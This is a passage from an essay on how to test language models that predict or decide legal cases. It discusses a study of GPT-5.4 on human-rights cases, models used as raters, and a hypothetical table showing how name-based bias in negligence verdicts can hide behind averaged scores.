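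They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts as the court had stated them and asked it to reason through each case and predict the outcome. They used three prompts. One did not describe the four steps, one included an expert's description of them, and one supplied the court's own guide for the model to work them out from. Three senior law students then compared 60 of the model's answers, covering 22 cases, with the court's reasoning and rated how fully each answer dealt with each step, on a scale up to 5.

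The model's average rating was 4.27 when it predicted the court's decision correctly and 4.20 when it didn't. The correlation between rating and correctness was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The expert's prompt produced the best-rated reasoning but no better predictions. The model was right in 82 per cent of cases when the prompt didn't describe the steps and in 77 per cent with either of the other prompts. A program that always answered "violation" would also have been right in 77 per cent of cases, because that is how often the court had found one.

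Those accuracy figures are a good reason to distrust outcome scores. A program that always answers "violation" does no legal reasoning, and it is wrong every time a state was justified in restricting expression. An agreement score of 77 per cent is unimpressive given how often the court finds violations.

The finding that reasoning and correctness were unrelated is less secure. Most ratings were close to the top of the scale, which leaves little variation to compare with correctness, and the students' exact scores agreed only slightly more than chance. With 60 answers, the data are also compatible with a true correlation of about 0.3. The students rated how completely the model dealt with the steps, and a complete analysis can still strike the wrong balance. We would not expect a strong link in close cases, where competent lawyers who reason equally well reach different results.

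In *Tergek v Türkiye*, a case about printed material sent to a prisoner, the court accepted that the prison had acted lawfully because neither side disputed it. The model, which hadn't seen the parties' arguments, suggested that the restriction was probably unlawful but reached no firm conclusion. The court also thought it unreasonable to make prison staff check large numbers of photocopies for hidden messages. The model missed this practical point, and its analysis of whether the restriction was proportionate got a low score.

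Expert readers are expensive, so Raina and colleagues also tried GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as raters. The three models agreed with one another more than the students did, but their scores corresponded only weakly to the students' average. A tester who used language models as Volokh's panel would get consistent marks, but those marks might poorly reflect what lawyers find convincing.

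### Several scores side by side

Since each use calls for a different comparison, a tester can report several scores instead of choosing one. James Bryan Williams similarly proposes that a testing system support "multiple ground-truth conventions", from reference answers that a whole professional community shares to private ones that a single organization writes for itself. His reason is that the correct answer to a legal task often depends on the jurisdiction, the doctrine and the user's strategy. He is writing about tools that help with legal work such as drafting and research, but tests of verdicts need multiple conventions at least as much.

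Suppose a model finds the store negligent 70 times in 100 when the shopper has a familiar name and 62 times in 100 when she has a foreign one. It always states the notice requirement correctly and never mentions the name. Suppose also that 60 judges in 100 would find the store negligent with either name. The two versions of the justice test use the earlier invented figures for the cost of inspections.

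| Test | Reference answer | Familiar name | Foreign name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury | "Negligent" from 70 juries in 100 for the familiar name, 55 for the foreign one | Exact match | 7 points too high |
| Judge | "Negligent" from 60 judges in 100 for either name | 10 points too high | 2 points too high |
| Appellate | Either verdict, with the law stated correctly | 100% right | 100% right |
| Justice, as efficient precaution | "Not negligent" | 30% right | 38% right |
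| Justice, as equal respect | "Negligent" | 70% right | 62% right |

As a forecaster, the model is accurate for one shopper but overestimates the other's chances. If the second shopper relied on its forecast of a 62 per cent chance of winning $47,200, she would value a trial at about $29,000 and refuse the $28,000 that she ought to accept. As an adviser, the model gets the law right, but its advice would also have to include that juries differ and that her name may count against her. It would be a poor check on these judges because the name affects its answers but not their decisions.

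When used to decide cases, the model fails because it finds for the shopper with the foreign name eight fewer times in every hundred than for the other shopper, although the floor is the same. No single cell of the table shows this gap. The model still gets full marks on the appellate test, and under efficient precaution it scores better for the foreign name. A tester should therefore report the gap separately and treat it as a condition for passing, because averaging it with the other scores could hide it.

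A model used to decide cases has to reach a stable answer and give reasons that the losing side can challenge, as well as close the gap between names. If it found the store negligent 70 times in 100 under every name, it would still give opposite answers to the same file on different runs.

The table doesn't show which rows should count when they conflict. Williams leaves open who should maintain shared reference answers and who should resolve conflicts between rival ones, and calls these questions of institutional authority. The forecaster's user can choose the test, since she bears the consequences of a bad forecast. Two companies that agree to arbitration can choose their test together if both know what the machine's scores mean. A public court imposes its decisions on people who never agreed to any test, so a legislature or a higher court would have to choose the court's test, in public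 and before the first case.
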